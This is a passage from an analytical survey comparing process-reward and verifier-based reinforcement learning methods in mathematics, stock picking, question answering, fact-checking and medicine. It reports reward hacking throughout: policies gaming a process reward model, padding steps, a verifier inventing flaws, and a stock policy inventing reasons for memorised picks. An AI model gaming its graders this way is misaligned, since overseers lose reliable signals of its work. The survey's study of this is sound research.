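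The gate made more difference than the method of assigning credit. Even the crude product of step scores did better than GRPO when it applied only to prompts with no right answers. However, the collapse without a gate did not recur with a larger 7B policy, for which the ungated product averaged 40.9%, outcome-only GRPO 42.0% and VeriGate 43.6%. The 7B runs trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far the policy could move towards outputs the PRM scored highly.

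VeriGate reports improvements over GRPO of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains. The absolute gains are about 3.0 and 1.6 points. On AIME 2024, the 7B policy went from 6.67% to 10.00%, the equivalent of one more problem out of thirty, which counts as a 50% gain in the relative average. Dr.GRPO, a GRPO variant without a PRM, reached 26.6% with the 1.5B model, only 1.2 points below VeriGate.

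Summing scores over later steps may also encourage length. Consider two wrong rollouts, one with four steps that score 0.8 each and another with eight steps that score 0.5 each. The first step's sum is 3.2 in the short rollout and 4.0 in the long one, which gives advantages of 0.96 and 1.71. Training therefore reinforces the opening of the longer, worse rollout more strongly. The short rollout's last step gets an advantage of −1.27, although it scores as high as the first. VeriGate proves that adding the same amount to every sum, or multiplying every sum by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. This does not protect against padding, which raises the sums of some rollouts relative to others in the same group.

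Scoring with a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, tested whether the policies had gamed the PRM used in training. A policy trained on the product of scores averaged 0.51 from the training PRM but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, which suggests that it had adapted less to the quirks of one PRM. Fewer than 2% of either policy's answers were correct in this comparison, so VeriGate's higher score from Math-Shepherd did not lead to more correct answers.

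A policy can game a PRM and still learn something from it that helps on other problems. In a separate experiment, the 1.5B model trained only on 2,969 prompts that it had failed completely after a pass of GRPO. The product of PRM scores rose quickly, but correct answers on these prompts remained rare. The policy still averaged 23.4% on the six tests, compared with 14.9% after outcome-only training on the same prompts. VeriGate reached 24.7%.

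### What happens when the step check is exact

All these methods depend on a learned scorer, so their results mix the effect of rewarding steps with the effect of the scorer's mistakes. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, largely separate the two. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems about subjects such as schools and zoos. A program generated each problem from a graph that records every quantity and the quantities needed to calculate it.

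In one problem, the number of elementary schools in a city equals the number of high schools, which is 3. A parser searches the policy's solution for the step that defines the number of elementary schools, identifies the earlier quantities it uses, and extracts its value. The step is correct only if the quantity defined, the earlier quantities used and the value all match the graph. The process score is the share of the graph's quantities with a correct step.

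The check doesn't rely on a language model's judgment and gives the same result every time, but it is exact only in comparing solutions with the reference graph. It would reject a valid calculation that used different steps. It also ignores quantities that aren't in the graph, so it wouldn't penalize a false but irrelevant extra step. Both limits matter less here than in ordinary mathematics because the models had learned the same fixed solution format from the start.

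Zhang and colleagues compared outcome rewards with several blends of the form

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{outcome}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{process}}$$

and with a strict gate that paid for a right answer only if every required step was correct. The policies had first learned from problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14, which they could already solve occasionally, and the tests went up to 20. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, including the process check raised the success rate on the first attempt by 4–5%. A blend that gave the process score 80% of the weight worked well, and the strict gate brought further improvement.

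Blending is therefore not harmful in itself. Here the policy could hardly raise its process score without getting more steps right, whereas with a learned PRM it could raise the score by writing padding. The policy also still earned reward under the strict gate, probably because Zhang and colleagues had chosen training problems it could solve.

A solution counts as correct in the tests only if its answer and all its required steps match the graph, which is almost the same criterion that the process reward uses. Some of the improvement may come from solutions that already had the right answer and now also follow the expected steps. The model's checked reasoning did improve, but it may not produce more right answers. Zhang and colleagues recommend process rewards only with high-quality supervision.

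### Checking the verifier's criticisms

Proofs rarely come with a reference graph, and they often have no final answer to compare. For this reason, DeepSeek returned to learned checks in DeepSeekMath-V2, published in November 2025. It trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Human experts had scored a set of proofs the same way, and the verifier was rewarded for matching their scores.

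This reward had a loophole similar to the one in outcome rewards for mathematics. The verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws to justify it. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to rate whether the flaws existed and warranted the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that rating. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores remained as accurate as before. The second model also produced these quality figures, so some of the increase could reflect the verifier learning to write analyses which that model rates highly.

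DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores to train a policy that writes proofs. The policy also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward if its assessment agreed with the verifier's. The resulting system used a large amount of computation per problem and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university competition. That score is for the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the second check contributed.

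DeepSeek updated its verifier as the policy improved, whereas PROF, ReCode and VeriGate keep their learned scorers fixed. New proofs that were hard to judge became training data for the next verifier. To label them, DeepSeek ran the verifier many times on each proof and used further checks to confirm any flaws it reported. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Updating the verifier this way addresses the R1 report's objection that a PRM must be updated as the policy improves, but it takes considerable computation. If the verifier misses a proof's flaws on every run, the further checks have nothing to confirm, and the proof enters the next verifier's training data as correct.

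## The stock-selection experiment with noisy market returns

Trade-R1 tests whether checking the reasoning against the news still helps when the outcome reward is a noisy stock return instead of an exact answer. Training on returns alone made the reasoning much less consistent with the news, and adding the check prevented this without lowering returns. The evidence that the check led to better decisions is much weaker.

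### Training on a year of Chinese news

Sun and colleagues collected daily summaries of Chinese financial news from July 2024 to October 2025. They trained the policy, Qwen3-8B, on the news up to June 2025 and tested it on the last four months. Each day's news appears in 15 prompts, one for each investment style, so about 240 trading days yield about 3,600 training prompts. The policy can pick any tradable share on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges, except those the exchanges have marked at risk of delisting.

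The outcome reward is the return on the chosen stocks over ten trading days, weighted by company size, minus the return of the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. A further 0.15% is deducted for each purchase and each sale. One group of policies trained on this return alone. Two other groups also used the process score, either by adding it to the return (the fixed rule) or by using it to scale gains and losses (the dynamic rule).

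For the test, a program merges the picks from the different styles into one portfolio and gives more weight to stocks that several styles chose. It reinvests a tenth of the money each day. The paper's main text describes 15 styles, but its appendix describes 30 sampled ones, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Without further training, the same policies also picked US stocks over the same four months. This changed the language as well as the market, because the US news is in English.

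The training data may overlap slightly with the test period. A ten-day return for a prompt from late June depends on prices in July, so some training rewards use prices from the start of the test period unless Sun and colleagues dropped those prompts.

### Results on Chinese stocks

The table gives averages over five random seeds for the trained policies, with standard deviations where Sun and colleagues publish them. The Sharpe ratio is the return above a safe interest rate divided by how much returns fluctuate, so a higher ratio means more return for the risk. The largest fall is the biggest drop from a peak.

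| Chinese stocks | Return (%) | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall (%) | Process score | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI 300 index | 17.91 | 3.31 | 4.15 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 32.60 ± 2.62 | 2.79 ± 0.19 | 9.84 ± 1.19 | 0.897 ± 0.166 | 1.90 ± 8.7 |
| Returns only | 37.62 ± 1.77 | 3.03 ± 0.07 | 10.86 ± 0.11 | 0.437 ± 0.354 | 22.54 ± 22.7 |
| Fixed rule | 39.38 ± 1.19 | 3.07 ± 0.07 | 11.97 ± 0.35 | 0.956 ± 0.098 | 0.39 ± 3.0 |
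| Dynamic rule | 37.76 ± 1.65 | 3.04 ± 0.08 | 12.04 ± 0.13 | 0.974 ± 0.060 | 0.12 ± 1.5 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.15 | 2.58 | 9.41 | 0.543 | 20.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.86 | 2.78 | 6.73 | 0.818 | 5.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.80 | 2.70 | 9.79 | 0.575 | 5.26 |

Training on returns alone cut the process score by more than half and raised the hallucination rate from 1.9% to 22.5%. This is the experiment's best evidence that noisy rewards damage reasoning, because these policies never received the judge's score as a reward and so had no incentive to raise or lower it.

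Sun and colleagues think the policy memorised stocks that had risen during the training period and invented reasons for buying them. Such picks would score badly when the day's news doesn't mention them, because string matching would find no passages about them and the judge would have no evidence for the recommendations. Counting how many picks appear in the day's news would test this explanation without a judge.

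The dynamic rule raised the process score to 0.974 and earned almost the same return as training on returns alone, 37.76% compared with 37.62%. That is a good result for someone who wants investment advice with traceable reasons, because the rule made the reasoning better supported without lowering returns. But it also counts against the idea that better-supported reasoning finds better stocks, since policies whose reasoning often had little to do with the news did just as well.

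Much of the lead over the index also existed before training. The untrained policy finished 14.7 points ahead of the CSI 300, and the policy trained with the dynamic rule finished 19.8 points ahead. Part of this lead may come from the choice of index, because the policies could buy smaller companies that the CSI 300 excludes. *Alpha-R1* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a related study of stock selection, reports that buying and holding the smaller companies of the CSI 1000 returned 32.5% over 2025, compared with 22.2% for the CSI 300.

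The index had a better Sharpe ratio than every model in the table. Its largest fall was 4.15%, about a third of the largest fall under the dynamic rule. An investor who borrowed to double a holding in the index would have made roughly 36% before interest, with a largest fall of about 8%. The fixed rule's policy fell almost as far as the dynamic rule's, so the dynamic rule's bias towards volatile stocks, calculated earlier, probably doesn't explain the deeper falls.

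### Results on US stocks

| US stocks | Return (%) | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall (%) | Process score | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | 10.43 | 2.42 | 2.98 | – | – |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 16.90 ± 4.01 | 2.18 ± 0.42 | 5.06 ± 0.85 | 0.774 ± 0.284 | 6.86 ± 17.6 |
| Returns only | 12.63 ± 1.23 | 1.71 ± 0.17 | 5.61 ± 0.38 | 0.659 ± 0.353 | 14.05 ± 26.0 |
| Fixed rule | 11.40 ± 2.75 | 1.47 ± 0.38 | 5.88 ± 0.54 | 0.758 ± 0.312 | 9.19 ± 21.1 |
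| Dynamic rule | 15.34 ± 4.29 | 1.95 ± 0.50 | 5.40 ± 0.82 | 0.777 ± 0.308 | 7.99 ± 19.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.37 | 2.57 | 4.52 | 0.585 | 21.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.24 | 3.11 | 3.99 | 0.768 | 5.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.30 | 2.66 | 5.78 | 0.471 | 37.06 |

In the new market, the dynamic rule had the highest average return of the trained policies, 2.7 points above training on returns alone and 3.9 points above the fixed rule. Sun and colleagues conclude that it generalises best, but its results varied so much between seeds that both leads could be due to chance.

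The untrained policy is the more important comparison. It had a higher average return than all three trained versions, a higher Sharpe ratio, a smaller maximum drawdown and a lower hallucination rate. Its process score was 0.774, almost the same as the dynamic rule's 0.777. Their returns differed by well within the spread, so the results don't show that the dynamic rule made US picks worse, but they give no sign that it made them better either.

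The dynamic rule had raised the process score by 0.077 on Chinese news. If the policy had learned a general habit of sticking to the evidence, or a general trick for getting higher scores from the judge, some of that gain should have carried over to US news, but none seems to have. The policy may have learned something specific to the Chinese summaries, or the change of language may have hidden whatever it learned.

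Training on returns alone also lowered the score less here, by 0.115 compared with 0.460 on Chinese stocks. This fits the memorisation theory, since a remembered list of Chinese shares is of little use for picking stocks in New York.

### One judge for training and testing

Sun and colleagues name only one judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, and describe no human evaluation. The process score they report is also the score that the fixed and dynamic rules reward. The high scores on Chinese stocks therefore show that training raised the rewarded score on news from new days, but not whether an independent reader would find the reasoning better. *VeriGate*'s test with a second process reward model showed how far two scorers can disagree about a policy trained on one of them.

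The hallucination rate doesn't settle the matter, because Sun and colleagues never define it. It could be the share of outputs that contain an invented claim or the share of claims that are invented. The judge that gave the process scores may also have produced it. On Chinese stocks, Claude 4 Sonnet's hallucination rate was four times DeepSeek-R1's, even though their process scores were similar.

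The published spreads for the process score and the hallucination rate don't show how much a repeated training run would differ. Five hallucination rates that average 0.12% can't have a standard deviation above 0.27%, because none of them can be negative. The published figure is 1.5%, so it must describe the variation between individual outputs, not between the five training runs. The spreads for returns don't have this problem, since each run produces one portfolio.

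The score may also penalize a model for adding true facts that the retrieved passages don't contain. Before any training, Qwen3-8B scored higher on Chinese stocks than the larger models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B may have invented less, or the larger models may have used more facts from their training data, which the judge would count as unsupported. A model that mostly repeats the prompt avoids this problem. Human readers could distinguish between the two explanations by checking a sample of the low-scoring traces.

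An LLM judge might also accept a fluent argument with wrong numbers. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found that models wrote coherent and persuasive stock analyses but repeatedly misread figures or miscalculated in them. Without comparing Doubao's verdicts with those of financial analysts, nobody can say how many such errors passed the check.

### The two ablations

Sun and colleagues tested two parts of their design by replacing them. They first compared the dynamic rule with the plain product of return and process score.

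| Rule | Process score on gains | Process score on losses | Hallucination on gains (%) | Hallucination on losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.711 | 0.578 | 10.4 | 17.6 |
| Dynamic | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the policy trained with the product rule learned to reason badly on losing picks, which shrinks the penalty. But the policy writes its reasoning before the outcome is available, so it would have to predict which picks will lose. Vague or conflicting news could also cause both weak reasoning and losses. The comparison omits the untrained policy's scores on gains and losses, which would show how large the gap was before training.

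The score on gains is stronger evidence against the product rule. The rule rewards good reasoning whenever a pick makes money, yet the score on gains is only 0.711, well below the untrained policy's overall 0.897. This fits the calculation that the product rule gives sound reasoning no average advantage when gains and losses are equally common.

The dynamic rule's scores on losses may come from relatively few cases. Its overall score of 0.974 is very close to its score on gains, so if both come from the same test outputs, losses made up at most about 12% of them. In that case, the test contained little of the adverse trading in which Sun and colleagues say the rule keeps reasoning grounded.

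The second ablation removed the retrieval step, so the judge received the entire prompt. A policy trained with this judge returned 26.45% on Chinese stocks, compared with 37.76% when the judge received only retrieved passages. It also had a lower process score (0.807) and a higher hallucination rate (2.7%). The policy did worse than the untrained one on all three measures, which suggests that training with a poor check can be worse than not training.

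Sun and colleagues blame the length of the text. That is plausible, but they infer it from the trained policy's results instead of comparing the two judges' verdicts on the same traces. It is also unclear which version of the judge scored the policies in the test. If the retrieval version scored both, it favoured the policy that had trained with it. The difference in returns is the more convincing part of this ablation because it doesn't depend on any judge.

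### Four months of trading and a fixed stopping point

Four months contain about eight separate ten-day periods. The five runs traded through the same months, so the spread between them reflects differences in training and sampling, not chance in market returns. A strategy that favours a few industries could beat the index in all five runs because those industries happened to do well. Sun and colleagues limited the test to recent months so that the outcomes could not be in the models' training data, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the method over a full cycle of rising and falling markets.

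*Alpha-R1*, whose test was three times as long as Trade-R1's, shows how uncertain such returns can be. Its policy earned an annualised 47.87% from the companies in the S&P 500 during 2025, compared with 19.34% for buying and holding them. Jiang and colleagues resampled blocks of trading days to see how much the return might have varied. With blocks of five or ten days, the 95% range still reached zero. They also calculated a deflated Sharpe ratio, which estimates how likely a result is to reflect skill after allowing for the number of strategies tried. Across four groups of stocks, it was between 0.39 and 0.85, below the usual standard of 0.95.

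The length of training matters even more for whether the policy learns to game the check. Sun and colleagues stopped at a preset step, before training had converged, to save computation. They leave open whether a longer run would lead the policy to find subtle ways around the check, which they call "verifier hacking".

By then, the policy had little room to improve its score. When nearly every rollout scores about 0.97, differences in return account for most of the update, and the check mainly penalises rollouts whose text no longer satisfies the judge. Further training would then favour whichever picks make money, as long as the policy can still write an acceptable justification for them. A score near the maximum doesn't rule out gaming, as *ReCode*'s run without a gate showed.

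### Related financial studies

No independent replication of Trade-R1 seems to have appeared. *Alpha-R1* comes closest in method, but six of Trade-R1's eight researchers also worked on it. It too trains Qwen3-8B with GRPO on market returns. Instead of picking stocks directly, the policy reads descriptions of 40 factors, which are formulas for ranking stocks, and chooses up to ten that suit current market conditions. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, looks for contradictions, invented content, repetition and similar faults, and gives a penalty *P* that Jiang and colleagues rescale to between 0 and 1. The adjusted reward is

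$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r - |r|\,P$$

Like the dynamic rule, this rule shrinks badly reasoned gains and enlarges badly reasoned losses, at most doubling them. But it reduces a gain with the maximum penalty to zero, whereas the dynamic rule would only halve it. In the earlier example of four rollouts, with *P* set to one minus the process score, the unsound winner's advantage would be 0.56 instead of 0.65.

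Jiang and colleagues compared their judge's scores with those of three finance reviewers, who scored a sample without knowing the returns or which model had written each response. They report high agreement but give no figure. When they trained without the judge, the policy went from choosing about ten factors to about two. They didn't test that policy's returns, and they say they don't claim that the judge improves returns. They describe the judge as a way to keep the reasoning consistent, not as proof that the reasoning is true or reveals how the model decided.

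*Alpha-R1* tests whether the news affects the model's decisions, which Trade-R1's ablations do not. A version trained without news returned 34.63% instead of 47.87% on S&P 500 stocks, and 31.79% instead of 40.57% on CSI 300 stocks. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) proposes a more direct test for models that predict what a particular investor will do. It removes one kind of evidence at a time, such as the investor's trading history or the market news, and measures how much the prediction changes. A similar test could show whether Trade-R1's policy would recommend the same stocks without the passages it cites.

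Other work supports the premise that profit is a poor measure of reasoning quality. In *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026), four of five models were more profitable than an expert benchmark, but their reasoning varied widely in quality and often connected poorly to actual events. The study did not train the models, so profit and reasoning quality can diverge even without reinforcement learning on returns.

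Other methods improve the reward without asking a judge whether the reasoning is sound. *Trading-R1* (2025), an earlier method for training trading models, rewards a fixed structure in which each opinion comes with a quotation and its source. It added this reward because longer reasoning had made a small model less faithful to its input. A structural check is easy to run, but a well-formatted quotation can still be irrelevant to the decision. *FinSMART* (2026) instead changes how the reward uses market returns. It trains a model to judge whether news is good or bad for a stock, and rewards a prediction only if the market reaction meets two conditions, one of them a minimum size. It also found that returns on the day of publication gave a less noisy signal. Trade-R1's ten-day returns leave more time for unrelated events to move the price.

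*Multi-Dimensional Behavioral Evaluation of Agentic Stock Prediction Systems* (Al Ridhawi, Haj Ali and Al Osman, 2026) provides the most thorough check of the judges. The system being judged is a numerical forecaster, not a language model. Three judges from different companies (GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro) score records of its decisions on six aspects, such as whether it detected a change in the market and how quickly it recovered from errors. To test the judges, Al Ridhawi and colleagues corrupted one aspect of a record at a time, and the judges identified which aspect was faulty. Low scores then became penalties in the system's reward.

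After three rounds of this training, the forecaster's average error in predicting next-day prices fell from 0.61% to 0.54% on held-out data from 2017 to 2025. This measure doesn't depend on the judges, so the improvement can't come merely from raising their scores. The judges' scores also had a correlation of 0.72 with later risk-adjusted returns, although the records include recent forecast errors, which may have influenced the scores. The result may not carry over to Trade-R1, because a language model can write a more convincing account of a decision without changing the decision. The forecaster can't do this, because software logs its actual settings and calculations.

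## Training experiments in question answering, fact-checking and medicine

Questions with known answers make a cleaner test than stock picking, because the outcome reward depends much less on luck. Policies trained with additional rewards for using evidence usually became more accurate and scored better on evidence support. But in CRAFT, which combines a judge with rewards based on labelled answers and documents, the judge contributed only a small part of the gain.

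### What answer rewards leave uncorrected

Search-R1 trains a policy to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and rewards only the final answer. Zhou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge whether the thoughts of a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 policy used the text it had just retrieved. Claude judged that they did in 68.5% of cases on Natural Questions and 56.4% on HotpotQA. ReSearch, the best of the other search policies on HotpotQA, reached 58.6%.

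In one trace, the policy has to find what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. It retrieves a passage that names her and Samuel Sachs as the parents of Walter Sachs, a banker. It then writes that there is no information about her husband, repeats the search and answers "partner", which was her son's position.

Adding a reward for output format made the problem worse. A version of Search-R1 with this reward got slightly more answers right on Natural Questions (48.8% compared with 48.0%), but its thoughts used the retrieved text in only 24.1% of cases. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of turns and had to answer. Its last thought contained the answer 3.2% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the version without the format reward.

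Mistakes can also cancel out. Liu and colleagues show a trace from an untrained model asked for the average income in the home country of a television series' creator. The model correctly identifies the creator as Aaron Spelling, but then confuses him with a singer from an irrelevant document and concludes that he is English. It still answers with the average American salary, $59,039, which is correct.

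In other traces, the reasoning is better than the answer. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to answer from a set of documents with citations, or to refuse if the documents don't contain the answer. Some of the models reasoned that they had found enough evidence, then refused to answer, giving as the reason that they had found nothing relevant.

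Their main reward covers answers, citations and refusals but not the reasoning. A statement that contains a correct answer earns 0.5. An entailment model then checks the citation, which adds 0.5 if it supports the statement and subtracts 0.5 if it doesn't, for a total of zero. For models that write out their reasoning, training with GRPO raised the average of the answer, citation and refusal scores by 11.5 points.

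To address the contradictory refusals, Sim and colleagues added an entailment score measuring whether the reasoning supports the choice to answer or refuse. The reasoning and the response then agreed more often in most comparisons, but the refusals did not consistently improve. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal score rose from 61.6 to 68.4 on one of three question sets and fell on the other two. Qwen3-4B's score fell slightly on two sets. Mixed results are reasonable for this kind of reward because a policy can remove a contradiction by correcting its decision or by changing its reasoning to fit a bad one.

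### How much CRAFT's judge contributed

CRAFT's full reward is the sum of four scores between 0 and 1, for following the format, answering correctly, listing the right documents, and satisfying the LLM judge. Liu and colleagues trained policies with and without the judge's score, keeping the other scores. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter policy that writes a plan and a document list. Exact match is the share of answers that match a reference answer, ignoring details such as punctuation. Support is the share of traces that the judge accepts as a whole.

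| Question set | Measure (%) | Before training | Trained without the judge | Trained with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | Exact match | 35.83 | 51.53 | 53.13 |
| MuSiQue | Support | 58.47 | 81.96 | 83.87 |
| HotpotQA | Exact match | 56.47 | 62.49 | 64.06 |
| HotpotQA | Support | 83.30 | 94.81 | 96.31 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Exact match | 57.87 | 76.47 | 78.23 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Support | 76.92 | 94.67 | 96.79 |

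On MuSiQue, the full method raised exact match by 17.3 points and support by 25.4. The judge contributed 1.6 points of the gain in exact match and 1.9 of the gain in support. Across the three question sets, it contributed between 8% and 21% of the gains. Most of the improvement in the judge's own measure therefore came from rewards that don't involve the judge. This is plausible for questions that require several facts, because a policy that selects the right documents and reaches the right answer will often have reasoned correctly in between.

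Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three simpler output formats, for a total of four pairs of trained policies and twelve comparisons. Adding the judge produced small but very consistent gains of 1.6 to 2.0 points in exact match and 1.5 to 2.3 points in support. They evaluated each policy ten times, but repeated evaluations don't show how much the results would change if the policies were trained again.

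One of the simpler formats has only reasoning and an answer, with no document list to reward. This makes it closer to stock picking, where such a reward is impossible. On HotpotQA, training a policy with this format lowered support from 93.7% to 93.0% without the judge, but raised it to 95.0% with the judge. On MuSiQue, support rose from 76.5% to 81.7% even without the judge or a reward for listing documents, so rewarding the format and the right answer was enough to improve support somewhat.

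The full method also helped on MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles that the policy had not seen in training. Exact match rose from 56.6% to 63.5% and support from 19.0% to 48.7%. The method transferred better than Trade-R1 did when its policy moved from Chinese to US stocks. But the judge still rejected more than half of the traces, and the comparison doesn't include a policy trained without the judge, so the judge's contribution in the new domain is unknown.

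### Small rewards for using retrieved text

VERITAS uses labelled answers but not labelled documents. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, up to 0.05 for using the retrieved text, and up to 0.02 for stating the answer in the last thought. Zhou and colleagues compared different combinations of these rewards. All policies in the table start from Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures are averages over seven question sets.

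| Reward | Exact match (%) | Thoughts that use retrieved text (%) | Answers found in the last thought (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.1 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Answer and format | 43.6 | 36.3 | 15.0 |
| Answer and retrieved text | 44.7 | 69.7 | 86.9 |
| Answer and last thought | 43.9 | 65.2 | 86.5 |
| Answer, retrieved text and last thought | 44.5 | 69.3 | 87.0 |

The reward for using retrieved text brought nearly all the benefit, and adding the other reward made little difference. The figures for retrieved text here aren't comparable with the earlier ones from Claude because a different checker produced them. On HotpotQA, this checker accepted 61.4% of the answer-only policy's thoughts and 71.8% after training with the retrieved-text reward.

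Zhou and colleagues conclude that better use of evidence leads to more correct answers, but the results on individual question sets don't fit that explanation well. On Natural Questions, the share of thoughts that use retrieved text rose from 76.2% to 93.3%, while exact match rose by only 0.4 points. Exact match rose most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, by 4.2 points, even though the share of thoughts that use retrieved text rose only from 34.9% to 35.4%. The reward may have improved accuracy in some other way, for instance by changing how the policy searches.

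The gain in accuracy is also uneven. Two of the seven question sets account for about two thirds of it, and one of these, Bamboogle, has only 125 questions, so its 3.1-point gain is about four more correct answers. Three further training runs with the retrieved-text reward averaged 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, all slightly below the main reported figure but good evidence that the method's own result is stable.

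### Requiring complete evidence for a verdict

A fact-checking policy can reach the right verdict for incomplete reasons, for example by checking only one part of a claim whose two parts are both true. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a gate to discourage this. Its policy can search up to three times before deciding whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. It also lists the pieces of evidence behind its verdict.

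Human annotators or experts have already marked the necessary evidence in such collections of claims, so a program can compare the policy's list *P* with the marked list *G*:

$$R = 2wL + \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|} + F$$

*L* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and *F* is 1 for a correct format. The fraction is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so it falls if the policy misses evidence or cites irrelevant items. The validity weight *w* is the gate. For a verdict of "supports" or "refutes", it is 1 if the policy cites all the marked evidence, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. For "insufficient", it is always 1.

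Suppose a claim has four marked pieces of evidence, and a policy cites two of them and reaches the right verdict. It receives 0 for the verdict, 0.5 for the evidence and 1 for the format, a total of 1.5. If it cited all four, it would score 4. Without the weight, the totals would be 3.5 and 4, so citing the other two pieces would add only 0.5 points instead of 2.5.

He and colleagues tested this by training policies without the weight. Their Qwen policy's coverage, the share of responses that cite all the marked evidence, fell sharply after about 60 steps. They infer that the policy had found a shortcut to the right verdict. Coverage later partly recovered but stayed below that of the policy trained with the weight. The shortcut appeared even though the policy still received a separate reward for evidence, probably because that reward was small next to the 2 points for a verdict. When they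 removed the evidence reward instead, the overlap between the two lists improved for about 40 steps and then declined.

The table shows how the full reward changed the 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The policy was trained on claims from FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER but not on the other three collections. For claims with insufficient evidence, the published measures relax the requirement to find all the evidence.

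| Claims | Right verdict, before and after (%) | Right verdict with all the evidence (%) | Right verdict with exactly the right evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 49.6 → 61.2 | 24.2 → 36.3 | 16.9 → 28.9 |
| EX-FEVER | 42.7 → 61.1 | 19.9 → 32.5 | 17.6 → 31.7 |
| FEVER | 62.8 → 69.6 | 47.2 → 55.9 | 19.0 → 49.1 |
| SciFact | 54.4 → 63.4 | 37.3 → 43.2 | 22.8 → 38.8 |
| HOVER | 62.3 → 63.7 | 50.5 → 55.1 | 46.3 → 53.7 |

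The headline gain of 30 points on FEVER comes mostly from leaving out irrelevant citations. The share of correct verdicts with all the evidence rose by only about 9 points. On FEVEROUS, about 41% of the trained policy's correct verdicts still lacked some of the marked evidence.

The gate could also favour "insufficient evidence", since this is the only verdict that needs no citations to earn its 2 points. Suppose the policy has found half the evidence and assigns a 60% probability to the claim being true and 40% to there being insufficient evidence. Because of the gate, "supports" earns no verdict points even if it is right, whereas "insufficient evidence" earns 0.8 points on average. Users may want a cautious verdict when the policy has found too little, but that verdict will be wrong whenever the evidence exists.

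More than half of the gain in fully correct responses on EX-FEVER came from claims with insufficient evidence, but nearly all of the gain on FEVER came from the other claims, so the results don't show a general shift towards caution. He and colleagues attribute the improvement on insufficient evidence to more careful judgment, but they don't separate that from the effect of the exemption.

The labels make this reward hard to game with fluent writing, which can't change the items on the annotators' list. But the program doesn't check the reasoning trace, so a policy could cite the right sentences, misinterpret them and still get the full reward if its verdict happened to be correct. The program would also reject sound evidence that the annotators had not marked.

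### Scoring each step of medical reasoning

Medical reasoning involves judgments that a list of documents can't capture, such as whether a finding applies to a particular patient. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a checklist based on evidence-based medicine. It covers asking a clear clinical question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the final decision.

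Clinicians helped design the initial checklist of 26 yes-or-no criteria. A language model applied them to 300 reasoning traces, and Zhang and colleagues used the results to revise the checklist. They merged criteria whose scores were closely correlated, removed those that nearly every trace passed or failed, and had a model rewrite those that rarely applied. After three rounds, 15 criteria remained, and a medical expert made the final edits. This procedure makes the criteria better at distinguishing between traces, but it can also remove an important criterion because traces rarely fail it, such as a test for a dangerous omission that 96% of traces pass.

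During training, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judges each step against the criteria that apply to it. For example, it judges a search on acquiring evidence and the final answer on assessing the decision. FaithMed compares a step's score with those of other steps that followed similar evidence. It then adds this process advantage to the usual advantage for a right answer:

$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + 0.05\,A_{i,k}^{\text{process}}$$

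FaithMed's formula blends the two signals after normalising each one separately. The order matters when every rollout for a prompt is right. In the earlier example with process scores of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52, adding the score to the reward before normalising, as CRAFT does, gave the best rollout an advantage of 1.73. With FaithMed's formula, the same relative lead would add only about 0.09.

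Scoring steps individually also shows which parts of a rollout deserve credit. One rollout might have a good search that scores 0.8 and a poor answer that scores 0.2, while another has these scores reversed. Both average 0.5, so a single score for the whole rollout couldn't distinguish them. With step scores, training reinforces the good search in the first and the good answer in the second.

The published comparison tests this directly. The table gives average accuracy on seven medical question sets for two sizes of Qwen3. In the last two columns, the models first learned to imitate correct reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1.

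| Reward | 1.7B (%) | 4B (%) | 1.7B after imitation (%) | 4B after imitation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6 | 52.5 | 41.0 | 54.2 |
| Outcome only | 41.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 57.4 |
| Outcome and one process score per rollout | 41.5 | 56.8 | 43.8 | 57.1 |
| Outcome and step scores | 47.8 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 59.5 |

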